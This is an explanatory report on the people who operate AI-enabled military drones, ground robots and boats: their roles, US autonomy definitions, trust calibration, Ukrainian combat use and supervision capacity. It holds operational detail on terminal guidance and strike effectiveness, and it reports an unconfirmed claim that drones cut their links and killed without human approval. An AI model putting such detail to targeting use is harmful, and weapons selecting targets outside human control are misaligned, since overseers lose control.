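# Operators of AI-Enabled Military Robots: Tasks, Training and Oversight

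## Who operates military robots, and what do they not know about them?

Military robots are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that work without a crew on board. Armed forces use them to watch an area, carry supplies, clear mines, jam radios and attack targets. People steered most of the early ones by remote control and still steer many robots this way. Many now also carry artificial intelligence (AI) that picks out objects in a video feed, keeps the machine on course after the radio link drops, or recommends what to do next. Their operators are mostly service members who had no part in building them. Most of the public evidence about these operators is American, and the main source of wartime experience is Ukraine. Other armed forces may divide the work differently.

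A soldier might fly a small quadcopter over a tree line to check a road, watching the video on a tablet. Software draws a box around a shape under the branches and labels it "tank, 94%". The soldier can fly closer, switch to the thermal camera, dismiss the box or report a tank. The tablet does not show which features of the picture produced the label, what pictures the software was trained on, or whether anyone tested it over wet forest in November.

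### Operator, integrator, developer, commander

That soldier is an operator, a person who directs or supervises a robotic system in use but did not design, program or train it. Developers design, program, train or test the system, usually at a company or a government laboratory. A commander decides whether, where and for what purpose the unit uses it. An integrator, whose role falls between operator and developer, is a technically trained soldier who adapts, connects and repairs robotic systems for a unit.

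The US Army's special operations school has only just begun to teach integration as a separate trade. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes its first class of "robotics and technology integrators", which graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May 2026. The school runs another course for operators, who learn to pilot, deploy and maintain commercial and military robots. Integrators learn the underlying architecture, including networking and how data moves between systems, so that they can take apart, modify and rebuild a robot when the standard equipment does not solve the problem. Back in their units, they also plan how commanders will use robots and defend against the enemy's. Wasickanin writes for the school's public affairs office, so the account is better evidence of what the Army wants from integrators than of what they achieve in the field.

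People differ in whether they can see or change the system's code, model, training data and test results. The code is the written program. The model is the large set of numbers that training produced, and the training data are the examples used in that training. Test results record how often the system was right and under what conditions. Access varies with the contract and the country, but it is typically divided as follows.

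| Role | Usually sees | Can usually change | Usually cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The interface: video, labels, scores, warnings | Route, camera, exposed settings, whether to accept a result | Code, model, training data, detailed test results |
| Integrator | The interface, plus hardware, network connections, data formats and logs | Radios, payloads, configuration, software the unit writes itself | The vendor's model and training data, unless the contract grants access |
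| Developer | Code, model, training data, test results | All of these, by issuing a new version | Much of what happens in the field on a given day |
| Commander | Operators' reports, summaries of tests, approved uses | The mission, the limits on use, the unit's procedures | The inner workings, and often the live screen |

The commander's row deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets respond to machine advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note that an organization's standard procedures may require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such an order would repeat the machine's mistakes even if their own judgment was sound.

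### How the Pentagon sorts its AI workforce

The Pentagon's 2020 AI Education Strategy, produced by its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a similar distinction. It grouped personnel by what they do with AI. People who "employ" AI are end users of tools made by others, and people who "create" AI design and build those tools. Four other groups (lead, drive, embed and facilitate) covered senior leaders and the staff who manage, field and support the technology. The quadcopter pilot clearly employs AI, while the integrator falls somewhere between employing and creating it.

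The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office absorbed the office behind that scheme, and that Congress, in the fiscal 2022 defense law, told the department to assess gaps in AI skills among civilian and military personnel. Much of the sorting has since moved into a catalog of jobs. A management board approved 11 data and AI work roles in September 2022 and 8 software engineering roles in January 2023, according to *Cyber Workforce Management*, a page from the Pentagon's chief information officer. The catalog now holds 74 work roles under seven headings, according to the same office's *Cyber Workforce Framework*.

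The change is mixed for robot operators. The catalog defines the data and AI workforce as personnel who "drive and support" AI-enabled capabilities, a description that fits a data scientist much better than a soldier flying a quadcopter. The 2020 strategy, by contrast, gave users their own category.

The Defense Department has also not finished filling in the catalog. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department promised to assign the new role codes to actual jobs by September 2026 and to complete the wider task by March 2027. As of September 2025, it had sent GAO no further update.

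Meanwhile, far more people now use AI in some form. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported that the Pentagon's general AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July. These people use office tools rather than operate robots, but they belong to the same broad class of user. Training policy has begun to follow, at least for cybersecurity staff, as Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*.

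### What the operator decides, and what the machine decides

Some kinds of system leave more to the operator than others. The usual American reference is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that perform some functions by themselves.

Teleoperation is direct remote control of a robot's movements by a person. The closest term in the Directive is "remotely operated platform", which means a platform under the active control of an operator who is not on board.

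A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as one formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to engage its members. A whole type of target, such as every tank of a given model, is too broad to count as a specific target group.

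An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which a supervisor can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. People easily mistake these for semi-autonomous weapons because both have somebody at a screen, but a supervised autonomous weapon fires even if that person does nothing, while a semi-autonomous one has no target until the operator selects it.

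AI decision support is software that identifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject the result. Kahn and colleagues cite the American Maven Smart System, which helps staffs identify targets, and Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and make recommendations. Other decision support software routes forces, allocates supplies, or drafts courses of action (proposed plans stating which forces do what and when). The Directive does not define decision support. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the scouting quadcopter with its "tank, 94%" label, even if an artillery crew fires based on that label.

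People disagree about how these definitions apply to real weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, gives the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as an example. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between drone and operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon, but its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out the strikes.

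Another example is the Altius drone from the American company Anduril, which by some accounts can run an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. The drone therefore looks autonomous by capability but semi-autonomous by procedure. This confusion can arise because the Directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous ones by what their users *intend* them to do. An operator could find that a setting or an order has changed a weapon's category even though the machine is the same.

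It is also unclear how the Directive applies to groups of targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original selection of the formation still allows the swarm to hunt for them one at a time. It is equally unclear how the Directive treats newer planning software that carries out several steps by itself before any weapon is involved. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the Directive, so the January 2023 wording may not be the last.

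### Why learned software is hard to judge from outside

Autonomy and machine learning are separate. Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, long before today's image-recognition software, and a teleoperated drone may carry a modern classifier. Machine learning is the main reason a system is opaque to its user.

Older military software tends to follow fixed rules. For example, an alarm might sound when a radar contact flies faster than 300 meters per second, comes within 20 kilometers and sends no friendly code. A crew that knows this rule can work out the alarm's failures in advance, such as missing a drone that flies at 50 meters per second or sounding for a friendly jet with a broken transmitter.

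An image classifier has no such rule to read. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and color of each point. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, and produces a raw score for each possible label. During training, developers feed it labeled pictures, measure how far its scores are from the right answers, and use an automatic procedure to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this many times. Nobody writes code saying that tanks have turrets. Any regularity in the pictures that lowers the error can end up in the weights, including turrets, but also track marks, or snow if most of the tanks were photographed in it.

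A common final step turns the raw scores into percentages. If the score for label *k* is *s*ₖ, its share is

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

where *n* is the number of labels. Suppose the software knows only tank, truck and car, and gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so "tank" receives 54.6 out of 58.3, or 94%. The shares always add up to 100% across the labels the software knows. A combine harvester under a tarpaulin therefore has to come out as some mixture of tank, truck and car, and it may well come out as 94% tank. Designers can add an "unknown" label or a cutoff, which helps with some strange objects and misses others. The percentage also compares labels only with one another. Whether objects marked 94% really are tanks 94 times in 100 is something only testing can establish.

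A crew notices a jammed gun at once but can easily miss a wrong label, because it looks just like a right one. Kahn and colleagues write that current AI in general often makes mistakes by producing plausible but false outputs. The cause of a wrong label is also hard to identify. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the possible sources of failure, and several of these could put the same wrong label on the tablet.

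Developers cannot read a model's millions of weights as a set of rules either, but they can run thousands of labeled pictures through it, sort the mistakes by weather or distance, look for a gap in the training data and retrain it. An operator sees one picture at a time and may never find out whether the model labeled it correctly.

### Competence and trust without access

An operator can reasonably reach user-level competence, which is the ability to use a system as intended and notice when it is failing, without being able to inspect its code, model or training data. The quadcopter pilot shows this competence by noticing that the label flips between "tank" and "truck" as the drone circles, and checking with the thermal camera before reporting anything.

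Such competence does not require much theory, and few users know much theory when they start. Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets in 2025, and 33 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. In an earlier survey of 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, 25 people did. The cadets are future officers rather than working operators, and their academy teaches AI to everyone, so the average drone pilot may well know less.

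The operator needs to know the range of terrain, weather, targets and enemy action in which tests have shown that the system works. A classifier that passed trials only on desert roads at noon has not been shown to work over a snowy forest at dusk.

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when the pilot reports a tank because of the label although the video shows a harvester. It can also lead to inaction, as when a driver takes the road without checking further because the tablet showed no box. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting output that should be followed, as when the pilot dismisses a correct label because the software was wrong yesterday. Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants, so a pilot with calibrated trust would rely on the classifier over the desert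 road and double-check it over the forest.

Operators find it hard to judge how much to trust a system when they know about its testing only second-hand. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets identified aircraft, then received advice from a human or an AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Young, university-educated members of the public barely reacted to this difference. The researchers plausibly interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, although they assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be correct. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about testing that they could not check, and operators in the field are usually in the same position.

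## What does an operator do when the robot has AI on board?

AI on a military robot usually does one part of the job. It might drive a ground vehicle to a point on the map or steer a small attack drone over the last kilometer to its target. People still do most of the rest. They plan the mission, interpret the camera feed, step in when the software fails, and repair the robots that return.

### A mission from planning to repair

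Planning starts well before anyone switches the robot on, when a headquarters sends an objective or the crew proposes one. The headquarters may use its own AI targeting software. The crew then configures the robot for the mission. Ukrainian drone teams choose day or night sensors and an attack mode suited to ground vehicles or to aircraft, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French Institute of International Relations. Engineers tune each targeting module to a particular airframe, so a crew that brings the wrong module cannot swap it in the field.

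The crew also has to know what the drone can do that day. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Kharkiv sector, told the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that his strike drones are most dependable at about 20 kilometers. Flights beyond 30 kilometers require light winds, a light payload and nearly perfect batteries.

Long flights need more preparation, and software does more of the flying. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Ukrainian long-range drones usually follow more than 1,000 waypoints. Software on some of them compares the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain data to locate the drone. One operator receives a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he has never met.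 His drone, the Lyutyi, flies parts of the route by itself, and he flies most of the final approach by hand. With small attack drones, the operator usually flies the route and software flies the final approach.

Software on some Ukrainian drones can handle takeoff and hovering, The New York Times reported in *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), but pilots still have to get to the launch site. Yevhen, a pilot in Volkov's unit, walks 5 to 7 kilometers to his position, sometimes carrying equipment, because Russian drones watch for vehicles.

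Once the robot is moving, the software holds the course while the operator monitors the video, the battery and the radio link. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, displays link quality and has a cruise control that keeps height, speed and direction steady through a patch of interference. The pilot has to notice the signal failing and switch on the cruise control.

Identification is the step where software looks most capable and also needs the most checking. It can mark a vehicle faster than a tired person can find one. But in Volkov's experience, it makes errors around trees and sometimes misidentifies the glint of a puddle as metal, so his operators double-check its target locks.

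When a robot has no such software, people have to identify everything in its video themselves. *Robotic systems transform chemical defense training, enhance capabilities* (Buckley, 2026) describes soldiers at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, who specialize in chemical hazards and train with a remotely driven robot that sends back video. They gather around a monitor, name each object they see, and sketch the site, marking hazards and possible contamination. Software that drew a box around every drum and canister would reduce the searching, but someone would still have to judge how far the contamination might have spread.

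Intervention can mean redirecting the robot, taking the controls or calling off an attack. In western Ukraine, The New York Times watched a test of Underdog, a NORDA Dynamics module that fastens to an attack drone and steers it over the final stretch to its target. A test pilot named Janusz put a cursor over a moving car, approved the attack and lifted his hands from the controller. The unarmed drone dived at the windshield. Janusz took over at the last moment and banked away, then did the same thing again. He could do so because his radio link worked and he was expecting to intervene, but a pilot in combat may have neither advantage.

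Recovery and repair are still almost entirely human work. A drone that explodes on its target never returns, so the crew finds out what happened from another drone's video. When a drone disappears, people have to work out why. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an analyst in a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit says his team reviews the lost flight's route, altitude and radio data, and compares it with other lost flights over time to find a pattern. His pilots also need some engineering knowledge to diagnose and fix drones at their positions.

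### Ground vehicles

Combat engineers open paths through minefields and other obstacles, often under fire. At Fort Hood, Texas, soldiers of the US Army's 36th Engineer Brigade have been practicing this with robots in front, as Connery (2026) reports in *Innovating warfighting*. One of them, Specialist James Chubb, operated a self-driving vehicle from RACER, a Pentagon research program on off-road autonomy. He also operated ULTRA, a smaller all-terrain vehicle that lays smoke as it moves.

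Chubb gives the vehicle a GPS point, and its software finds the way there on most ground. If the route becomes too narrow or rough, he teleoperates the vehicle with a controller. He does this from a computer inside an armored vehicle, away from the breach. Chubb put a combat engineer's chances in a breach at about 8%. This is a soldier's remark, not a statistic, but it explains the appeal of working from a distance.

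The software has therefore taken over the easy driving. Chubb still has to choose a sensible destination, watch the vehicle's progress and decide when the ground is too difficult for it. If he takes over too early, he gives his attention to driving the machine could have done, but if he waits too long, the vehicle may get stuck in a ditch in front of the obstacle, with other soldiers behind it. Connery, who writes for the Army's own website, does not say how often soldiers took over or how often they did so too late. The brigade's commander said the remaining problems were connecting the robots to the brigade's planning systems and working out how to troubleshoot, maintain and replace them.

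Conditions at Fort Hood are also easier than on a battlefield. In Ukraine, debris, wrecked equipment and bodies change the terrain faster than developers can train software on it, and when a ground robot gets stuck, supplies don't arrive or a casualty is left waiting. Kostiuk and colleagues found that most Ukrainian ground robots still work under manual or semi-autonomous control within line of sight, and need constant maintenance. A typical unit has two or three robots for every 30 soldiers, which leaves none to spare for rescuing a stuck one. According to CSIS, people steered by remote control even in the December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, when dozens of ground robots and aerial drones fought without infantry.

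This may be starting to change. In November, Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) credited a new navigation module with saving more than 30% of ground robots, based on combat units' statistics. The maker was then preparing for mass production, and the figure depends heavily on which missions the units compared. On December 2, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported that a Ukrainian brigade and the system's maker had tested it in battle, and called the test the world's first ground robot mission under AI control.

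### Small attack drones

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through goggles or a screen showing the view from the drone's camera. Flying one by hand is difficult because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle directly, and CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds. At 100 kilometers per hour, a plausible speed for such a drone, it travels 55 to 85 meters in that time, so the pilot is steering by an outdated picture. Jamming or uneven ground often cuts the link altogether when the drone is close to the target.

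Automated final guidance steers a drone through the last stretch of an attack, when the operator may lose contact with it. The New York Times followed one such strike, by a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, near the occupied village of Borysivka. Another pilot had already lost two ordinary drones to jamming in earlier attempts. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Surveillance drone footage had shown signs of a Russian drone team in some warehouses. Bober checked the camera image against a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee dived. It lost contact with both men on the way down but still hit the outer wall, though nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone inside.

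Once the pilot has marked a patch of the picture and locked on, the software looks for that patch in each new video frame and adjusts the drone's heading and speed to stay on it. This requires no radio link because the camera and computer are on board. The simplest software follows visual contrast and needs no training on pictures of vehicles. More advanced versions use machine learning to classify the object, which helps them stay on it when branches or smoke get in the way.

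A contrast tracker will follow a barn as readily as a tank. During the NORDA test, Janusz turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the cursor briefly offered the van as a target before he steered away. Software with a classifier reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. ZIR, another Ukrainian module, can label infantry, tanks, trucks, civilian cars and minivans, but the label "minivan" doesn't indicate who is driving.

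The pilot makes the main decision before the final dive, when locking the drone onto a target. If the radio link holds, the pilot can still adjust the drone's aim toward a weaker part of the target, or abort. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer change that decision, even if another vehicle drives into view. NORDA's early modules could take control 400 meters from the target, and by summer 2025 its modules could do so from 2,000 meters. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers those distances in about 14 and 72 seconds. The longer range protects the drone from more jamming, but it also leaves five times as long for the scene to change.

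Drones that work this way count as semi-autonomous weapons, because a person has chosen the target. Some drones may have chosen targets themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses a claim by a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, that ten drones cut their own radio links around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar and killed some without human approval. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim, and officially it does not field systems that select and engage targets without human involvement. A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert also described Russian drones, flying in test groups of two to six, that reportedly need no operator to authorize the strike.

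### How common is automated guidance, and how well does it work?

Ukraine began buying AI-enhanced drones in quantity in 2024, when it ordered 10,000, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it contracted for that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that the military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million.

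The best-known sceptical assessment is *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published in June 2025 by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. It concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on frontline drones. The software had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on FPV drones could not recognize a target at 500 meters. In combat footage, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had meanwhile turned to drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which cannot be jammed.

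That judgment conflicts with much of what CSIS had reported three months earlier. CSIS gave an average recognition range of 1 kilometer in combat and described modules that could strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometers per hour. Companies selling the systems supplied some of those figures, so they probably reflect favorable conditions, while the institute's manufacturer was describing ordinary ones.

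Use has grown since then. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had delivered more than 50,000 modules to frontline units. That is still small beside Ukraine's total output of robotic systems, which *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) puts at an estimated four million for the year. The New York Times found that drones under full human control remained far more abundant and caused most battlefield wounds. In July 2026, however, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reported that AI guidance had spread on a large scale to short-range FPV drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The same month, the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал (2026) reported official approval of another FPV drone that can finish its attack after the link fails.

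The institute's assessment therefore looks fair for spring 2025 but outdated now. The current share is harder to determine. Ukraine's defense minister said in June 2026 that drones had hit more than 800,000 Russian assets since January (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*), but that total covers every kind of drone.

Estimates of how much the guidance helps are large but imprecise. CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80% with it. It describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, though its ranges allow for anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The estimated gain also depends on the pilot's skill, since CSIS reports that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50% of the time. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College's online journal, starts from that higher range and gives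 about 80% with AI, an improvement of 1.6 to 2.7 times. DroneXL (2026), citing The New York Times' reporting, gives a hit rate of over 70% for the drones from Schmidt's venture.

CSIS adds that a target which once took eight or nine drones may now take one or two. This could be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, the average number needed for one hit is 1/*p*. A success rate of 12% gives 8.3 drones, and 75% gives 1.3.

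The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 45 hit. The software's success rate is then 75%, but the unit's is 45%. Such a gap is plausible in Ukraine, because the institute's manufacturer said that crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target at all.

Technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that these tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both this and the high success rates can be true. Software does better than an average pilot whose video is breaking up, and CSIS counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as good enough, while an expert with a clear picture can aim for the thin armor. It is credible that the module helps ordinary pilots a lot under jamming, but the size of the gain will remain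 uncertain until somebody compares the same pilots, with and without the module, against the same targets.

### Naval drones

A naval drone is an uncrewed boat operated by a crew ashore or on another vessel. Ukraine has used them to push back the Russian fleet in the Black Sea. The remote crew does roughly the same work as a small ship's crew. It plans a route around patrols and other shipping, tracks the boat's position, speed and fuel, watches the video for vessels and obstacles, and decides what to attack. An autopilot can hold a heading between waypoints, but the crew has to notice when a fishing boat crosses the route.

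Ukrainian boats have reached Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles from Ukraine. A boat cruising at 25 knots would need 12 hours to cover 300 nautical miles, and the crew would spend most of that time watching empty water before a short, busy attack. Attacks have also become more complicated. Horowitz and colleagues describe Ukrainian boats that have shot down a helicopter and fighter aircraft with missiles, and others that release aerial drones against radars on shore. Someone in the crew now has to handle those weapons while someone else controls the boat.

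AI has had less effect on operating drone boats than on flying. In 2025 CSIS listed extending AI-enabled autonomy to sea and undersea craft among the major challenges ahead. The boats therefore depend heavily on their communication links and navigation signals, and an armed boat that loses them endangers everyone nearby. In 2026 jamming made a Ukrainian naval drone veer off course, and it exploded in a Romanian port. American drone boats also had accidents during trials in 2025, with no enemy involved.

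### Uncrewed aircraft that fly with fighters

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. Their operator may be a pilot who is already flying another aircraft and so cannot steer the uncrewed jet by hand. The pilot has to leave the flying to the jet's AI and give more general orders, such as to hold a position ahead of the formation or search an area of sky.

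According to Small Wars Journal, the program intends software to take on more of the sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force. Designers build legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start, an approach known as "compliance by design". On a patrol, for example, the uncrewed jet might detect an unknown aircraft, move to get a better sensor reading and report a probable enemy fighter. The pilot would then decide whether the report is good enough to justify firing a missile.

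This is a statement of intent, which is weaker evidence than the combat record from Ukraine. The hard part for the pilot will probably be making good decisions. A pilot dodging a missile may have a few seconds to consider a target that only the uncrewed jet's sensors can see, and a pilot with several such jets would have to divide those seconds among them.

The table compares the four kinds of robot. The drone times come from the calculation above, and the entries for uncrewed jets describe the intended design.

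| Robot | AI's task | Operator's task | Time available | If the link is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Drives to a GPS point | Sets the point, watches, takes over in hard terrain | Usually enough to stop and think, unless under fire | Teleoperation ends; the vehicle stops or continues to its point, depending on its settings |
| Small attack drone | Follows the marked target and steers the final dive | Flies to the area, identifies the target, approves the attack | About 14 to 72 seconds after lock-on | The drone completes the attack and nobody can call it off |
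| Naval drone | Holds a course; on most boats, little else | Navigates, watches for traffic, identifies targets, handles weapons | Hours in transit, far less near the target | The boat may drift or veer off course with explosives on board |
| Uncrewed jet flying with a fighter | Flies the aircraft, runs its sensors, coordinates its movements | Assigns tasks, decides on the use of force | Seconds in a fight, while flying another aircraft | The jet follows rules set before takeoff, such as returning to base |

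### The skills that AI removes and adds

Drone operators need steady hands less than they used to. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while an analyst cited by Gosselin-Malo said that it takes at least three months to bring a new pilot up to beginner level. Both can be right, because learning to operate the lock-on switch is a small part of learning to be a drone pilot. Pilots must also learn to handle radios, batteries, weather and repairs, and to find the target before locking on.

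The added skills are mostly matters of judgment. The pilot of a small attack drone has to choose when to hand control to the AI, waiting until the target is more than a few unidentifiable gray pixels but acting before the link is lost. The choice also depends on the pilot's skill. A beginner whose own attacks succeed 15% of the time should hand over whenever the target is certain. An expert with a clear signal and a view of the tank's weakest side might do better to keep control.

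Operators also need to know which conditions cause the software to make mistakes. Volkov's crews have learned to distrust a target lock near trees or standing water. Crews need many flights to learn this, and someone has to tell them afterwards which locks were wrong.

Operators still need the skills they used before AI, and those skills may be declining. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit, identified as Mr. Honchar, told The Washington Times (2025) that operators' abilities decline as they come to trust the machine, although he credited automated classification with tactical gains. The division of work at Fort Hood could have the same effect, because the software drives on the easy ground where a soldier could have practiced, and the soldier takes over where the driving is hardest.

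## How many robots can one person supervise?

An operator who only has to take over occasionally could use the spare time to supervise more robots, which appeals to armed forces that are short of people. An operator's fan-out is the number of robots they can supervise before some wait too long for attention. It depends on the robots, the task and the person, so a figure from one setting may be badly wrong in another.

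### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot that nobody attends to usually does well at first, then gets worse as it drifts off course or meets something it cannot handle. Neglect time is how long it keeps performing acceptably on its own. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right, including the time spent working out what is wrong. These two quantities give the usual formula:

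fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can supervise, is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While the first robot works alone, the operator can help four others for 15 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs help again.

The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, which starts from the share of an operator's attention that one robot takes up. Here that share is 15 seconds out of every 75, or 20%, so five robots take up all of it. The original formula uses "interaction effort" instead of interaction time, because most of the effort is thinking, and an observer with a stopwatch cannot tell when an operator is thinking about a robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall,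 Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) applies the same idea to how operators can use their free time, either for other tasks or for more robots.

Neglect time depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the robot itself. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot that follows a compass heading until it runs into a tree or a rock. Its neglect time falls if the trees stand closer together. A ground vehicle that drives unattended for ten minutes on a test range may do so for only one minute in a ruined village.

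A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Slowing the robot down lengthens it, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. More capable software may also lengthen it, but the extra interaction time can cancel the gain if the operator has to write elaborate instructions. Trust also matters, because an operator who doubts the software steps in before it fails. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, instead used activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. An armed drone might have a long activity time but still should not be ignored.

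A unit could also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until the team's results stop improving. This takes many trials, but unlike the formula, it accounts for the fact that interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember each extra robot's position, task and faults.

### When several robots need help at once

The simple formula assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption by adding waiting time:

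fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many robots someone will manage.

Queues form because several robots can need help at once. A fan-out of five requires each robot to need help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one. The table uses the same averages, 60 seconds of neglect time and 15 seconds of interaction time, but both vary randomly around them. The figures come from a standard queueing calculation originally meant for a mechanic who looks after several machines.

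| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help starts | Fan-out allowing for that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 7 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 12 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 19 seconds | 2.8 |

A team of three robots is within the limit calculated from its own waiting time, while teams of four and five exceed theirs. With five robots, the operator is idle for a fifth of the time, yet the average robot still waits 19 seconds. This happens because sometimes no robot needs help and sometimes three do, and the operator cannot use idle time to handle later requests. Four robots also keep the operator busy close to 70% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies showing that performance becomes significantly worse above 70%.

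Even this is optimistic, because it treats each robot's problems as independent. A jammer, a gust of wind or a network fault can affect all of them together. If all five robots need help at once, the last one waits 60 seconds, and a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers about 1.7 kilometers in that time. If no robot can safely wait more than 30 seconds, the operator should supervise at most three, even if the average workload is low.

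Researchers are still revising these models. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new model and reported that it was more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time.

### One commander and a hundred robots

In November 2021, two teams at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, each had one person direct a large swarm of robots through a mock town. This was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes the Northrop Grumman team's system, with which one user controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the other team, led by Raytheon BBN. On the main days of data collection,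 that team had 81 to 93 real robots available, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked much the same to the person directing the swarm.

Taranta and colleagues note that earlier work had put the limit at eight to twelve robots. OFFSET commanders supervised far more because they mostly gave orders to groups. On Adams and colleagues' team, the commander wore a virtual reality headset and could point to a building and order a search of its exterior. Software chose suitable robots nearby, and the robots planned their own routes. The team also prepared plans before the mission that launched dozens of robots at a time.

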